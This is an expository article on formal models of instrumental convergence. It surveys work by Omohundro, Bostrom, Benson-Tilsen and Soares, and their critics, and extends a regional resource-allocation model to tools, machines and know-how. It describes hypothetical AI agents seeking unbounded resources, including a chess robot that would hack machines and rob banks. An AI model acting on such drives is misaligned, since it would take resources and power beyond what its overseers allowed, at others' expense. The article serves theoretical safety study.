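# Tools, machines and know-how as resources in formal models of power-seeking agents

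## Why agents with different goals may want the same resources

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to want some of the same means. Suppose one artificial agent wants only to make as many paperclips as it can, and another wants only to make as much diamond as it can. Although their products have nothing in common, both agents need energy, a machine shop and the skill to run it, and each could make more of its product with more of all three. Someone who saw only the mines and power lines built early on might be unable to tell the two projects apart. The pair of goals comes from *Instrumental convergence*, an article on Arbital, an online reference site about AI safety.

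A *final goal* is something an agent values for its own sake, such as paperclips or diamonds. A *convergent instrumental goal* is a means that serves a wide range of final goals. A *resource* is anything an agent holds that makes actions available to it, whether or not using it consumes it. The claim that agents with different final goals may want the same resources matters because an agent that gathers enough of them gains *power*, the ability to achieve a wide range of final goals, and because others can then no longer use much of what it gathered. Philosophers and computer scientists first argued for the claim in words. Mathematical models of that argument came later and are easier to understand if one knows the argument first.

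### Omohundro's argument from physical need

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems will show certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He published the argument in conference proceedings in 2008 as *The Basic AI Drives*.

His argument for a drive to acquire resources starts with the premise that every computation and physical action takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work). His next premise, which Arbital quotes from the paper, is that "almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources". A system that picks the actions it expects to serve its goal best will therefore try to get more resources, even if its designers never mentioned them.

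Omohundro often uses the example of a chess robot whose only goal is to win games against good players. Omohundro (2009), in the lecture transcript *AGI-08 Talk*, warned that such a robot would try to break into other machines and steal resources, because its goal doesn't account for the harm to their owners. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, explained that the robot runs on computing power and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to acquire both, by hacking and bank robbery if necessary. It also has a reason to acquire resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from using them.

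The 2013 version treats acquiring resources and using them well as separate drives. The robot has to find and install a better search algorithm only once, and the algorithm then helps in every later game. Omohundro adds a rule for dividing what the robot already holds, the "resource balance principle". Under this rule, the last unit given to each subsystem should add the same amount to expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much the robot values the possible outcomes. If subsystem *i* gets rᵢ units, then ∂E[U]/∂rᵢ should be equal across all the subsystems that get anything. Suppose that one more hour of computing would win three extra games if spent on searching for moves, and one if spent on studying openings. Moving an hour from openings to search then gains about two games. If each further hour helps a little less than the one before, the robot should keep moving hours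 until the difference disappears. The rule suits resources that can be divided finely, such as computing time, but a model that includes machines has to allow for the fact that half a lathe is useless.

The argument has a gap because its central premise compares having more resources with having fewer, while an agent has to choose between pursuing more resources and doing something else with its time. Arbital gives the example of a traveller who wants to reach San Francisco and can buy a plane ticket from one seller for $20,000 or from another for $400. Buying the expensive ticket is better than staying at home, but it is still a poor plan. To show that a means is convergent, one has to show that, for most goals, no plan without it does better.

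Arbital still accepts the argument for resources, because "acquire resources" is a very broad category and the best plan is unlikely to lie wholly outside it. This reasoning doesn't support a narrow means, such as mining with pickaxes. That is a problem for anyone who wants to add tools and skills to a model. An agent with almost any goal is very likely to want some resource, but much less likely to want a particular machine or technique, so the modeller has to argue for each one separately.

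### Bostrom's version, and why technology has its own entry

Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) named this idea the instrumental convergence thesis and worded it more carefully. The thesis holds that some things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to question even this claim about likelihood.

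Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file tax returns because trouble with the authorities would interfere with nearly everything else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to file. He paired his thesis about convergent means with a second thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If so, an agent's intelligence reveals little about its final goal, and convergent means are one of the few things an observer can still predict. Even then, the observer can predict only what the agent will try to obtain, not how it will try to obtain it.

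His list of convergent means has five entries: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. Technology and resources may look like a single entry, but they act on different quantities. By better technology Bostrom means, at its simplest, a more efficient way of turning a given set of inputs into valued outputs. Suppose an agent holds *r* units of energy, and its technology turns each unit into *a* paperclips, so that it ends up with

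V = a × r.

Acquiring resources raises *r*, and improving technology raises *a*. An agent with 100 units of energy and a yield of 5 paperclips per unit makes 500 paperclips. Finding 20 more units would bring the total to 600, and so would raising the yield to 6. Doing both would bring it to 720, a gain of 220, which is more than the two separate gains of 100 combined because the better yield also applies to the new energy.

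The same product illustrates Bostrom's point that the value of resources depends on the available technology. One more unit of energy is worth *a* paperclips to this agent. If *a* is zero, the energy is worth nothing, just as crude oil is worth nothing to someone who can neither refine nor sell it.

Technology also changes how much effort it takes to acquire resources. Bostrom's example is the von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from whatever it finds. Building and launching one working probe would give an agent access to a large part of the observable universe, provided nobody else lives there. When so little effort yields so much, even slightly useful resources are worth having. An agent that cared only about what happens on its home planet could still use distant matter to build defences around the planet, or computers to work out better uses of what is on it.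 Even an agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources after making the last one, to check its count again and again, as long as checking didn't require giving up anything it cared about and no other action seemed likely to serve its goal better.

On Bostrom's account, impatience would not stop the expansion either. Suppose the agent discounts the future exponentially, so that a gain *t* years away counts for only e^(−δt) as much as the same gain today. A probe launched in the remote future then has a tiny present value, but the resources needed to launch it are discounted by the same factor, apart from a constant for the wait between launch and gain. If the launch would be worth those resources when the time came, it is worth planning for now.

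Bostrom concludes that a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals that can settle policy on its own, would seek unlimited resources, assuming that it has or can develop very advanced technology. He grants that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent without easy ways of gathering or converting resources, and that an agent which arrives after its rivals may find nothing left to take. An agent must also obtain a technology, learn to use it and fit it to the equipment it already has. Even a singleton might decline a technology because it had no use for it, because it discounted the future too steeply to invest, or because the technology could threaten its own stability. Whether a technology is an improvement also depends on the goals by which it is judged. The mechanised loom made weaving more efficient, but handloom weavers who expected to lose their living by it had good reasons to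 oppose it.

### The vocabulary of a model

A modeller who wants to argue about such conditions precisely needs a fixed set of terms. A bakery can illustrate all of them.

The *state* describes everything the model covers at one moment, including what is in the oven, how much flour is on the shelf and whether the door is open. An *action* is something the agent can do at one time step, such as putting a tray of dough in the oven. The *transition function* is the rule that gives the next state, or the next stock of resources, from the current one and the action taken. In the bakery, it specifies that dough becomes bread after forty minutes in the oven and is burnt after three hours.

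A *strategy* is a plan for what the agent does, and how it divides its resources, at each step of the whole period. The baker's strategy for the day might be to use the oven for loaves until seven and for pastries after that. A *utility function* represents a final goal by giving each outcome a number, which is higher the more the agent values that outcome. A baker who cared only about feeding the street might score a day by the number of households that have bread by nine.

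The remaining terms classify what an agent holds. *Raw material* is used up in production, as flour is when it goes into a loaf. Flour is itself a miller's product, so what counts as raw depends on which stages of production the model includes. *Capital* is anything produced that helps to make other things and survives use, such as the oven. Building the oven means giving something up first. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, writes that an agent whose values mostly concern the future has reason to invest resources now, forgoing every other use of them, in order to control more later. People want many things only for what they lead to. If Anyone Builds It, in *Wouldn’t AI only care about the digital realm?*, traces a plastic spoon back through the factory that moulded it to the chemical plant that made the plastic, neither of which matters to the person eating.

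*Technology* covers the machines and techniques that turn some resources into others. The oven is therefore technology as well as capital, and the method of proving dough overnight is technology too. *Know-how* is the part of technology that an agent can copy and use in many places at once. Two shops can bake from the same recipe at the same time, but they cannot both use one oven at once. Economists call the oven *rival* and the recipe *non-rival*. A baker's skill falls in between, because she can teach it to an apprentice, but only over months. A modeller has to decide how easily the agent can copy a skill before treating it as know-how.

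### What formal statement adds

With these terms the core of Omohundro's argument takes a few lines. Let A(R) be the set of actions open to an agent that holds resources R, and let U(a) be the utility of the outcome of action *a*. The best the agent can do is

V(R) = the largest value of U(a) for any *a* in A(R).

Suppose the agent's resources increase from R to R′. If every action available with R is still available with R′ and has the same utility, the agent can still choose the action that was best before. So V(R′) ≥ V(R), whatever the agent's final goal.

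The inequality is "at least as large", so the agent gains only if some newly available action serves its particular goal better than all the old ones. The proof also assumes that extra holdings do no harm, but gold in the house may attract burglars, and a monk under a vow of poverty would object to owning it at all. The inequality also leaves out any utility the agent loses in getting from R to R′. If that loss is *c*, acquisition is worthwhile only when V(R′) − c > V(R), as in the example of the traveller with two tickets.

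*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent that spends resources across the separate regions of a small universe. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expected readers who already found Omohundro's argument obvious to find their theorems trivial. They wanted the model to help people who disagree about whether a powerful agent would trade with others, take from them, or leave them alone to find the assumption that divides them. This is useful because two people can argue about resources without noticing that one of them has assumed free acquisition.

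A proof cannot show that its own assumptions hold. A theorem that a second oven never reduces the day's bread applies to every bakery that meets its conditions, but someone has to check the floor space and the rent to know whether a given bakery meets them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares claimed to have vindicated the informal arguments only as far as their simple models apply to reality. They conceded, for example, that no practical algorithm can maximise expected utility exactly in a realistic environment, so a result about a perfect maximiser may be a poor guide to what a limited one will find.

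Convergence is the claim that agents with many different goals, placed in the same world, would want the same resources. Modellers should therefore decide how resources work before they choose a goal. Otherwise they can easily design, by accident, a world where the chosen goal happens to need whatever the model supplies.

1. What counts as a resource? The list may stop at energy and matter, or it may include the oven and the recipe.
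2. How does the agent allocate its resources? If each item can serve only one use at a time, the model fits ovens and misdescribes recipes.
3. How do resources change from one step to the next? Some actions use things up, others wear them down or leave them intact, and a few produce more than they consume.
4. What does the agent want? The utility function settles which outcomes count and when they count, and whether a limited amount of resources could satisfy the agent completely.
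5. Who else is present? A second agent may own what the first one needs, and may sell it, defend it or get to it first.

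## The base model: regions, allocations and transitions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares answered all five questions with a few definitions, and they credit the core idea to the researcher Benya Fallenstein. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, announced the model in November 2015 in its post *New paper*.

Most later theorems about power-seeking start from a different model. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, traces them to a model that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, in which an agent moves between states but has no separate stock of resources. The older model is easier to build on for anyone who wants to track resources, such as a furnace and a pile of ore, through a plan.

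### Regions, states and actions

The universe consists of *n* separate regions. At each time step, region *i* is in one state, sᵢ, from a finite set Sᵢ. A clock tower, for example, might have only two states, "running" and "stopped".

At each step the agent picks one action aᵢ for every region, from the set Aᵢ of actions that could ever be possible there. The region's transition function Tᵢ then gives its next state:

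next state of region *i* = Tᵢ(aᵢ, sᵢ).

The tower's current state and the agent's actions there therefore fully determine its next state.

Every region has an action called HALT, which needs no resources, so the agent always has at least one action available. A region can still change under HALT. For example, Tᵢ can turn a forest from "half burnt" to "burnt" under HALT, so that a fire spreads when the agent doesn't intervene.

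### The stock and how it changes

Let ℛ be the set of all resources that could exist in the model, and let Rᵗ be the resources the agent holds at step *t*. At each step the agent allocates some or all of these resources to regions, and Rᵢᵗ is the share that goes to region *i*. The shares must be *disjoint*, which means that no resource can be in two of them. Every resource in the model is therefore rival, even know-how such as a recipe, because allocating it to one region prevents the agent from allocating it to another at the same step.

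Region *i*'s share, Rᵢ, determines the set of actions the agent can take there, Aᵢ(Rᵢ). For example, the agent can smelt with a furnace and a lump of ore, but not with the ore alone. A larger share doesn't have to permit more actions. A modeller may specify, for instance, that nobody can light an overfilled kiln.

The last ingredient is a *resource transition function* for each region, TRᵢ(Rᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ). It gives the set of resources that the agent gets back from region *i*, depending on the share, the action and the region's state. A tool that survives use is in that set, as is anything the action produces, while used-up material is missing from it. The next stock consists of whatever the agent left unallocated, together with everything that comes back:

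Rᵗ⁺¹ = (Rᵗ − all the shares) ∪ (everything the regions return).

The minus sign removes items from a set, and ∪ merges sets.

Under this rule, the stock is a set of named items, not a list of quantities, so two lumps of ore need two names. If two regions both return an item named "ingot1", the merged set contains only one ingot. The definitions also don't require matter to be conserved. When the agent digs ore out of a mine, TRᵢ adds the ore to the agent's stock, but the mine never runs out unless the modeller also makes Tᵢ record that the ore has left the ground.

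### One step with a furnace

Take a universe with two regions, a workshop and a clock tower whose clock has stopped because it lacks a weight. The agent starts with the stock

R⁰ = {furnace, ore1, ore2}.

It allocates {furnace, ore1} to the workshop and nothing to the tower, and leaves ore2 unallocated. It then smelts in the workshop and chooses HALT in the tower. Smelting uses up the ore, leaves the furnace intact and produces an ingot, so the workshop returns {furnace, ingot1}. The tower returns nothing. Removing the allocated items from the old stock leaves {ore2}, and adding what came back gives

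R¹ = {ore2} ∪ {furnace, ingot1} = {furnace, ore2, ingot1}.

The agent puts the furnace and the ore into the workshop in the same way. The furnace counts as capital and the ore as raw material only because the resource transition function returns the furnace but not the ore. If the modeller forgot to have the function return the furnace, it would vanish after a single use.

With an ingot in stock, the agent can repair the clock. The whole plan looks like this:

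| Step | Stock | Workshop | Tower | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {furnace, ore1, ore2} | smelt, using {furnace, ore1} | HALT | {furnace, ingot1} |
| 1 | {furnace, ore2, ingot1} | smelt, using {furnace, ore2} | hang the weight, using {ingot1} | {furnace, ingot2} |
| 2 | {furnace, ingot2} | HALT | HALT | |

At step 1 the agent can work in both regions because the two shares don't overlap. The agent takes only one action per region at each step, so a second furnace would not automatically speed up the smelting. The extra furnace would help if there were a second workshop, or if the modeller gave the first workshop an action that runs both furnaces.

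### Technology and space travel

Benson-Tilsen and Soares intended the catalogue to include much more than matter and energy. They suggest representing a technology by actions that replace input resources with output resources and are available only to an agent that holds the resources representing that technology. For example, smelting would be an action available only to an agent that holds a furnace. They don't develop the suggestion further, and their worked example contains only energy.

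They treat space travel similarly. The agent's actions in a distant region have no effect until it obtains and uses up the resources that represent the journey's prerequisites. This can be modelled by having the region's state record whether a probe has landed. Until one has, every action except landing leaves the region unchanged and yields nothing new. Landing requires a probe and fuel, uses up both and changes the record, after which the other actions take effect. The agent has to use up resources for access only once, whereas it has to allocate the furnace again each time it smelts.

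### What the agent wants and how it chooses

For each region, a utility function Uᵢ assigns a number to every state the region could be in. The agent's total utility is the sum over regions,

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

and only the final state counts. Suppose the agent cares about nothing except the clock, and values a running clock at 1 and a stopped one at 0. The plan in the table then scores 1. The furnace and the spare ingot add nothing to the score, because the stock is not part of any region's state. So the agent values its resources only as means, whatever goal the modeller gives it. To model a miser, one would have to make his vault a region and let its state record how much gold is inside.

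A strategy lists the agent's actions and allocations at every step and ends with HALT in all regions. It is *feasible* if each share comes out of the stock the agent holds at that step and permits the action the agent takes with it. The agent follows a feasible strategy with the highest utility, and several may tie. In the table, the agent smelts ore2, but a strategy that leaves ore2 alone also scores 1. Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't specify how the agent breaks ties, so their results concern the whole set of best strategies.

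Because only the final state counts, the agent is indifferent to any damage it repairs before it halts. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) restates the model as the "Regional Allocation Model", but adds up utility over all time steps up to a fixed last one. Suppose a garden is worth 10 when intact and 0 when dug up, and the agent can dig it up for clay and replant it later. If the garden is dug up for three steps out of six, Thorstad's agent gets 30 from it instead of 60, so it will dig only if the clay adds more than 30 elsewhere. The original agent gets 10 from the garden either way, so it will dig for any gain elsewhere.

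*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists the model among theorems that assume a discounted sum of rewards over time, but the original definitions include neither discounting nor rewards along the way. Readers who meet the model through its critics will need to check which version a criticism is about.

### Why extra resources never hurt

Benson-Tilsen and Soares remark that resources "are never detrimental". The simple argument for this compares one set of actions with a larger one. It must assume that every old action remains available and keeps its utility as the agent gains resources. In their model, one can prove this assumption for any number of steps.

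Let R and R′ be two possible starting stocks, where R′ contains everything in R and perhaps more. The claim is that the highest utility the agent can reach is at least as high from R′ as from R.

An agent that starts with R′ can copy a best strategy from R exactly, using the same shares and actions and never allocating the extra items. At the start, the regions are in the same states as in the original plan, and the agent holds everything the original agent holds. If both conditions hold at step *t*, the copied shares and actions take every region to the same next state and return the same resources. The agent also keeps everything the original agent left unallocated, plus the extras, so both conditions hold at step *t* + 1 and, by induction, at every step. The copied strategy therefore reaches the same final state and the same utility. The agent with R′ can always do at least as well as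 the agent with R, and it may have a better strategy available.

If the clock-mender also owned an anvil, for example, it could leave the anvil unused and still carry out the plan in the table. The proof works without assuming that larger shares permit more actions, because the agent can always allocate the smaller share.

The proof uses several properties of idle resources that real ones may lack.

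**They cost nothing to keep.** Unallocated items pass into the next stock without rent, guards or upkeep. Dolgov and Durfee (2011), in *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences*, studied a related model in which holding resources costs money. Their delivery company needs a truck to deliver furniture, a truck and a forklift to deliver appliances, which pay better, and a truck and a mechanic to repair a breakdown. The truck, forklift and mechanic cost 2, 3 and 4 units, and the company has 8, so it can have any two but not all three. If the truck starts in working order, the best pair is the truck and the forklift. If it starts broken, the company needs the mechanic and has to give up appliance deliveries. Dolgov and Durfee observe that the choice would be trivial without such limits, because the company should then take everything that might be useful.

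**Resources do not decay.** The update rule leaves every unused item unchanged. The conclusion would still hold if each item decayed separately, since a sack of flour that spoils unopened leaves the baker no worse off than if she had never owned it. It would fail if decay could spread between items, as when a mouldy sack ruins the good one beside it.

A region's next state depends on its current state and the action taken there, not on the agent's stock of resources. The model therefore can't represent a neighbour who starts arming when he sees the agent's warehouse fill up. If regions could react to the stock, the copied strategy might lead to different states, and the proof would fail at that step.

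The proof also compares agents that already hold their stocks. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that acquiring resources in reality may take time, change the environment or provoke a response.

Dolgov and Durfee prove that a model like theirs can reproduce any ranking of resource bundles in which more is never worse. It can't reproduce any other ranking, because a larger bundle permits every plan that a smaller one does. Such a model therefore assumes that extra resources are harmless before anyone has chosen a goal for the agent, which makes it fair to ask how much a result shows if it depends on that assumption. Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, makes a similar complaint that if power is defined as an ability without drawbacks, the claim that it is never bad to have is true by definition and uninteresting.

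Tarsney replies that elementary results of this kind can still be useful as idealisations. He compares positions by the *lotteries* (probability distributions over outcomes) that an agent can bring about from them. One position gives at least as much power as another if it offers every lottery that the other offers. Free information never reduces power by this definition, because an agent can ignore what it learns. But Tarsney concedes that real agents will rarely if ever face options they can rank this way, since most choices close off some possibilities that others leave open.

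That concession matters a good deal for capital. Suppose the agent has to use up clay and fuel to build its furnace. Its stock then changes from {clay, fuel} to {furnace}, and neither set contains the other. The proof shows that {clay, fuel, furnace} is at least as good as {clay, fuel}, but not whether the agent should build the furnace.

### What the other assumptions do

Dividing the world into separate regions allows Benson-Tilsen and Soares to describe an agent that doesn't care about a place but wants the resources in it. Regions can affect one another only through the agent's stock of resources. For example, smoke from a workshop in one region cannot dirty a clock tower in another, so a modeller who wants to include that effect has to merge the two regions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the assumption isn't entirely realistic, because although physical effects are local, space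 has no built-in boundaries.

Adding up utility region by region also rules out some ordinary goals. Suppose an agent wants a left glove in one region and a right glove in another, and values the pair at 1 and anything less at 0. A left glove alone is worth no more than no gloves, so adding it must leave U₁ unchanged. Likewise, adding the right glove must leave U₂ unchanged. The pair would then be worth 0, which contradicts the goal. The modeller can avoid the problem only by putting both gloves in the same region. Tarsney thinks a result that depends on such specific assumptions gives only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

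The agent is outside the universe and has no body in any region, so nothing can damage it and it cannot rebuild itself. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest representing its death crudely, by having certain states of certain regions permanently remove all its actions that have any effect. To represent computing power, they suggest letting the agent take an action that has an effect only once every hundred turns until it acquires particular resources. They call such devices "somewhat ad hoc".

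The agent needs a device like that because it is also a perfect optimiser. It knows every transition function and finds the best strategy without effort, so a faster computer would not help it. By contrast, Omohundro expected computing power to be one of the first things his chess robot would want. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that a version of the model with a limited agent might reveal further convergent goals, such as acquiring computing power or information about logical truths that are hard to compute.

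The modeller, unlike the agent, has to spend computation on the search. With 20 items in the catalogue there are 2²⁰ possible stocks, a little over a million, and a program that solves the model by brute force may have to combine each of them with every state of the regions. Dolgov and Durfee avoided that growth by allocating resources once, before any action takes place. This works for trucks and forklifts that already exist, but it cannot represent an agent that makes an ingot at one step and uses it at the next.

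Finally, the model has no deadline. The agent decides when to halt, and a long strategy counts for no less than a short one that reaches the same final state. The agent would spend ten thousand steps building a furnace if that were the only way to get one more running clock. Benson-Tilsen and Soares rely on this in their later example, the Bit Universe, where they show that certain finished plans are not the best by adding further steps to them. A best strategy still exists, because a finite number of regions with finitely many states has only finitely many possible final states.

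## Adding tools, machines and know-how to the model

A smith needs ore, a furnace, a method of smelting and perhaps a computer to plan the work. In the base model, all four are only names in a catalogue, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares left the details to whoever fills it in. A modeller can supply most of these details by asking five questions about each resource. The answers change either the allocation, which controls what the agent can do in each region, or the resource transition function TRᵢ, which controls what the agent gets back.

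### Does use consume it?

As in the smelting example, TRᵢ returns a resource that survives use and leaves out one that use consumes. Chemists call a substance that enables a reaction and comes out unchanged a *catalyst*. Coecke, Fritz and Spekkens (2014), in *A mathematical theory of resources*, extended the idea to resources of every kind. Write x ⪰ y if the available processes can turn x into y, and x + y for holding both. Then c is a catalyst for turning a into b if

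a ⋡ b, but a + c ⪰ b + c.

Ore and a furnace can become an ingot and a furnace, but ore alone can't become an ingot. One furnace is enough for any amount of ore, because it is available again after each ingot.

Coecke and colleagues give an example from geometry. Nobody can construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a compass and straightedge. Someone who already has a drawing of a circle of radius 1 next to a square of area π can do it for any circle, by finding the new circle's radius and multiplying the square's side by it. The drawing remains intact and can be reused for other circles.

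Whether something is a catalyst depends on what else the agent holds. An agent with ore, clay and fuel might build a furnace itself, so borrowing one doesn't make the ingot newly possible. But a borrowed furnace lets the agent get the ingot and keep the clay and fuel, so it is still a catalyst for that conversion.

Baez, Foley and Moeller (2019), in *Network Models from Petri Nets with Catalysts*, define "catalyst" more strictly. They work with Petri nets, diagrams in which processes turn some tokens into others, and they call something a catalyst only if no process in the net changes its amount. This definition fits a fixed fleet of boats but excludes any furnace that the agent can build or scrap, so a model of capital needs the looser definition.

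Some formal models of production cannot represent tools. Coecke and colleagues prove that catalysts, which are resources that production needs but does not use up, cannot exist under two conditions. The first is that whenever a stock yields two products, it can be split into a part that makes one and a part that makes the other. The second is that if two stocks are equivalent, and a portion of one is worth at least as much as a portion of the other, then the rest of the first is worth no more than the rest of the other. Suppose that ore and a furnace yielded an ingot and a furnace under these conditions. One part of the stock would yield the furnace, so it would be worth at least as much as a furnace. The rest would be worth no more than the ore, yet it would yield the ingot, so the ore alone would have been enough to make the ingot. Real furnaces violate the first condition, because the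 same furnace has to make the ingot and still be there at the end. A modeller who gives each output its own list of inputs can therefore exclude tools by accident.

Most tools wear out eventually. *Nets with Mana* (Genovese, Loregian and Palombi, 2021) addresses this problem in biochemistry, where enzymes enable reactions but degrade over time. It gives each reaction a number of remaining uses, called mana after the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. Each use subtracts one, and at zero the reaction stops, however much raw material is left. A catalyst is the special case in which the mana never decreases.

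In the base model, the modeller can get the same effect with the names furnace3, furnace2 and furnace1. Smelting with furnace3 returns an ingot and furnace2, while smelting with furnace1 returns only the ingot. A repair action could turn furnace1 and some clay back into furnace3. For machines, the count should belong to the machine. The basic version in Genovese and colleagues attaches it to the reaction, so a furnace that smelts ore and fires pots would have two counts, and firing pots would never bring it closer to failing as a smelter.

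### Does it decay when idle?

The base model carries unallocated items into the next step unchanged. To allow for decay, the modeller can add a function D that gives what remains of a set of idle items after one step:

Rᵗ⁺¹ = D(Rᵗ − all the shares) ∪ (everything the regions return).

D might turn fresh milk into sour milk, and sour milk into nothing. Extra resources still never hurt the agent if D(Y) contains everything in D(X) whenever Y contains everything in X. The proof by copying a strategy then works as before. Mould that spreads from one sack of flour to the next violates this condition.

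D applies only to unallocated items, so if TRᵢ returns everything unchanged under HALT, the agent can keep milk fresh forever by allocating it to a region where nothing happens. To prevent this, TRᵢ has to apply the same decay to items that sit unused in a region.

Upkeep fits the same scheme. A lathe rusts under D unless the agent puts it and some oil into a workshop and chooses "maintain", which uses up the oil and returns the lathe. Owning the lathe still does no harm, because the agent can always let it rust. Coecke and colleagues point out that nuclear waste, by contrast, takes treatment, safe storage and time to get rid of, so it has something like a negative value. They advise against assuming that an owner can dispose of every resource for free, but the base model does assume this, since the agent can leave anything unallocated indefinitely. Waste therefore belongs in the state of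 the region where it lies, so that it can lower the agent's utility or spoil later actions.

### Can it serve two regions at once?

A resource can be rival even if using it doesn't consume it. Baez and colleagues give the example of a doorway wide enough for only one person. Walking through doesn't use up the doorway, but two people who want to go through have to decide who goes first.

Under disjoint allocation, only one region can use a given resource at a time, even if the resource is a technique. Suppose two regions each contain a half-burnt forest, which burns down at the next step if the agent chooses HALT there. Saving a forest takes a pump and a firefighting method. The agent has two pumps, pump1 and pump2, and one item named "method", and it values each surviving forest at 1. Because it can allocate the method to only one region, it saves one forest and scores 1. In reality, two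 crews can apply the same method at the same time, so the score should be 2.

The mistake is harder to spot when nothing happens while the agent waits. If the forests stayed half burnt, the agent would save one and then the other, and the model would give the right score despite the mistake. Baez and colleagues found a similar effect with boats that carry people to an island one at a time. In their basic formalism, a second boat adds nothing, because two boats making one trip each count as the same process as one boat making both trips while the other sits idle. They note that in real life a second boat does allow more ways of doing the job. A test of whether a model handles rivalry correctly therefore needs a fire, a deadline or something else that makes waiting harmful.

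In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), the economist Paul Romer puts non-rival resources at the centre of a theory of growth. He compares a design for a new product with a person's ability to add. Both are intangible, but the ability to add is tied to a human body, which can't be in two places or solve many problems at once. That ability is also lost when the person dies, whereas a design remains after its designer's death.

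His main example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on the design of a 20-megabyte disk drive. One factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can use the same design. If F(A, X) is the output from a design A and rival inputs X, then

F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X).

Suppose the firm had also doubled the engineering time, and that 20,000 hours would have produced a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could make. Doubling everything would then have tripled the total storage the firm produced. In symbols, F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X).

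In the base model, the second factory would need a second design, which would take another 10,000 hours. So the model understates what an agent gains from more factories when it has a good design, and from a good design when it has many factories. The firefighting method is worth two forests to an agent with two pumps and two fires, and a hundred forests to an agent with a hundred of each. In the base model, a single copy of the method is worth one forest in both cases.

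### Can the agent copy it, and at what cost?

There are at least two ways to repair the model. The working for both is original here and doesn't come from Benson-Tilsen and Soares.

The simpler repair takes know-how out of the stock and puts it in a shared set K, which the agent never has to allocate. The actions available in region *i* then depend on its share and on everything the agent knows:

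Aᵢ(Rᵢ, K).

When an action in any region yields new know-how, the modeller adds it to K for the next step. With the method in K, the agent sends one pump to each forest and saves both.

This repair requires the new assumption that learning something never removes an action. In the base model, the agent could ignore an extra item by leaving it unallocated. Here it can't stop K from affecting a region, so the proof that extra resources never hurt works only under this assumption. A modeller who dislikes the assumption can instead let the agent choose a subset of K to apply in each region, and these subsets can overlap.

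The other repair keeps know-how in the stock and adds a copying action. An agent with method1 and a sheet of paper chooses "copy" in some region, which uses up the paper and returns method1 and method2. The copy needs a new name because the union would merge two items both named method1. The agent can use the copy only from the next step on, and it can't use the original elsewhere while copying it. One copy becomes eight in three steps if every copy can be copied at each step, or in seven steps if the agent can make only one new copy per step.

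Romer's test for choosing between the repairs compares the cost of the second copy with the cost of the first. Reproducing a design costs almost nothing compared with creating it, so a design can go into K. Teaching a second person addition costs as much as teaching the first, so a skill should stay in the stock, with a copying action that is slow and uses many resources. The copying action implies that a master baker who spends a step teaching an apprentice doesn't bake during that step.

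For simplicity, Romer assumes that designs are free to copy, and writes that his argument still holds if this is only nearly true. Boldrin and Levine (2002), in *Perfectly Competitive Innovation*, instead built a model of competitive innovation with constant returns, challenging the established view that non-rival ideas lead naturally to increasing returns and that innovation needs monopoly power. One reason to doubt Romer's assumption is that people use an idea only through a copy of it, such as a printed sheet or a trained worker, and each copy is rival.

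The disagreement matters most when time is short. Suppose copying the firefighting method uses no resources but takes one step. If the fires are already burning, a new copy comes too late, so an agent with one copy saves only one forest, while with K it saves two. If the agent made the copy a step before the fires began, the two repairs give the same result. They also differ over long distances. K gives every region new know-how at the next step, but a probe in another solar system can use only what it carried and what has reached it since. For regions that far apart, the modeller should use copies that take time to arrive.

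### Does it fit more than one use?

In the base model, the agent can use a furnace in one region and then in any other region at the next step. Moving it takes no fuel or extra time, which is more realistic for a hammer than for a blast furnace. To make the move use fuel, the modeller can include the location in the resource's name and add a transport action that turns furnace-north and some fuel into furnace-south.

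Some capital can't move. A model can represent a dam either as an item, dam3, that permits actions only in region 3, or as part of region 3's state. This choice changes what counts as acquiring resources. A *null action* is one that yields no resource beyond those put into it. If the dam is part of the region's state, building it adds nothing to the stock and is therefore a null action, even if the dam later supplies power to every other region. Building it is a non-null action if dam3 is an item in the stock. It is therefore better to keep capital in the stock when trying to prove that an agent will acquire it.

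A machine can also be specific to a purpose. A lathe helps make parts for many products, but a paperclip press does little except bend wire into paperclips. In the model, the lathe adds actions to Aᵢ(Rᵢ) in many regions, while the press adds them in only one. Only an agent that cares about that region, or can use what it returns, has a reason to want the press. A modeller can most easily assume the conclusion here, by making every machine useful in every region. Agents with different goals will then all want every machine, but only because of that assumption.

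When agents can convert tools into other resources, how specific a tool is to one goal becomes a matter of degree. An agent with no interest in paperclips still has some use for a paperclip press if it can melt the press down for steel. The press is then worth up to the value of the steel minus the value of the resources used to melt it.

### Named items or quantities?

The five questions leave open whether to list resources by name, as the base model does, or by amount. Coecke and colleagues illustrate the consequences of this choice with two toy theories, one about fruit and one about proficiency in arithmetic and biology. Both theories permit the same conversions, in which people can only lose what they have, by eating fruit or losing proficiency. They differ in how two holdings combine. Someone with 3 apples and 5 bananas and someone with 4 apples and 1 banana together have 7 apples and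 6 bananas. If the same numbers are levels of proficiency, the pair reaches level 4 in arithmetic and level 5 in biology, because a team is as good in each field as its best member.

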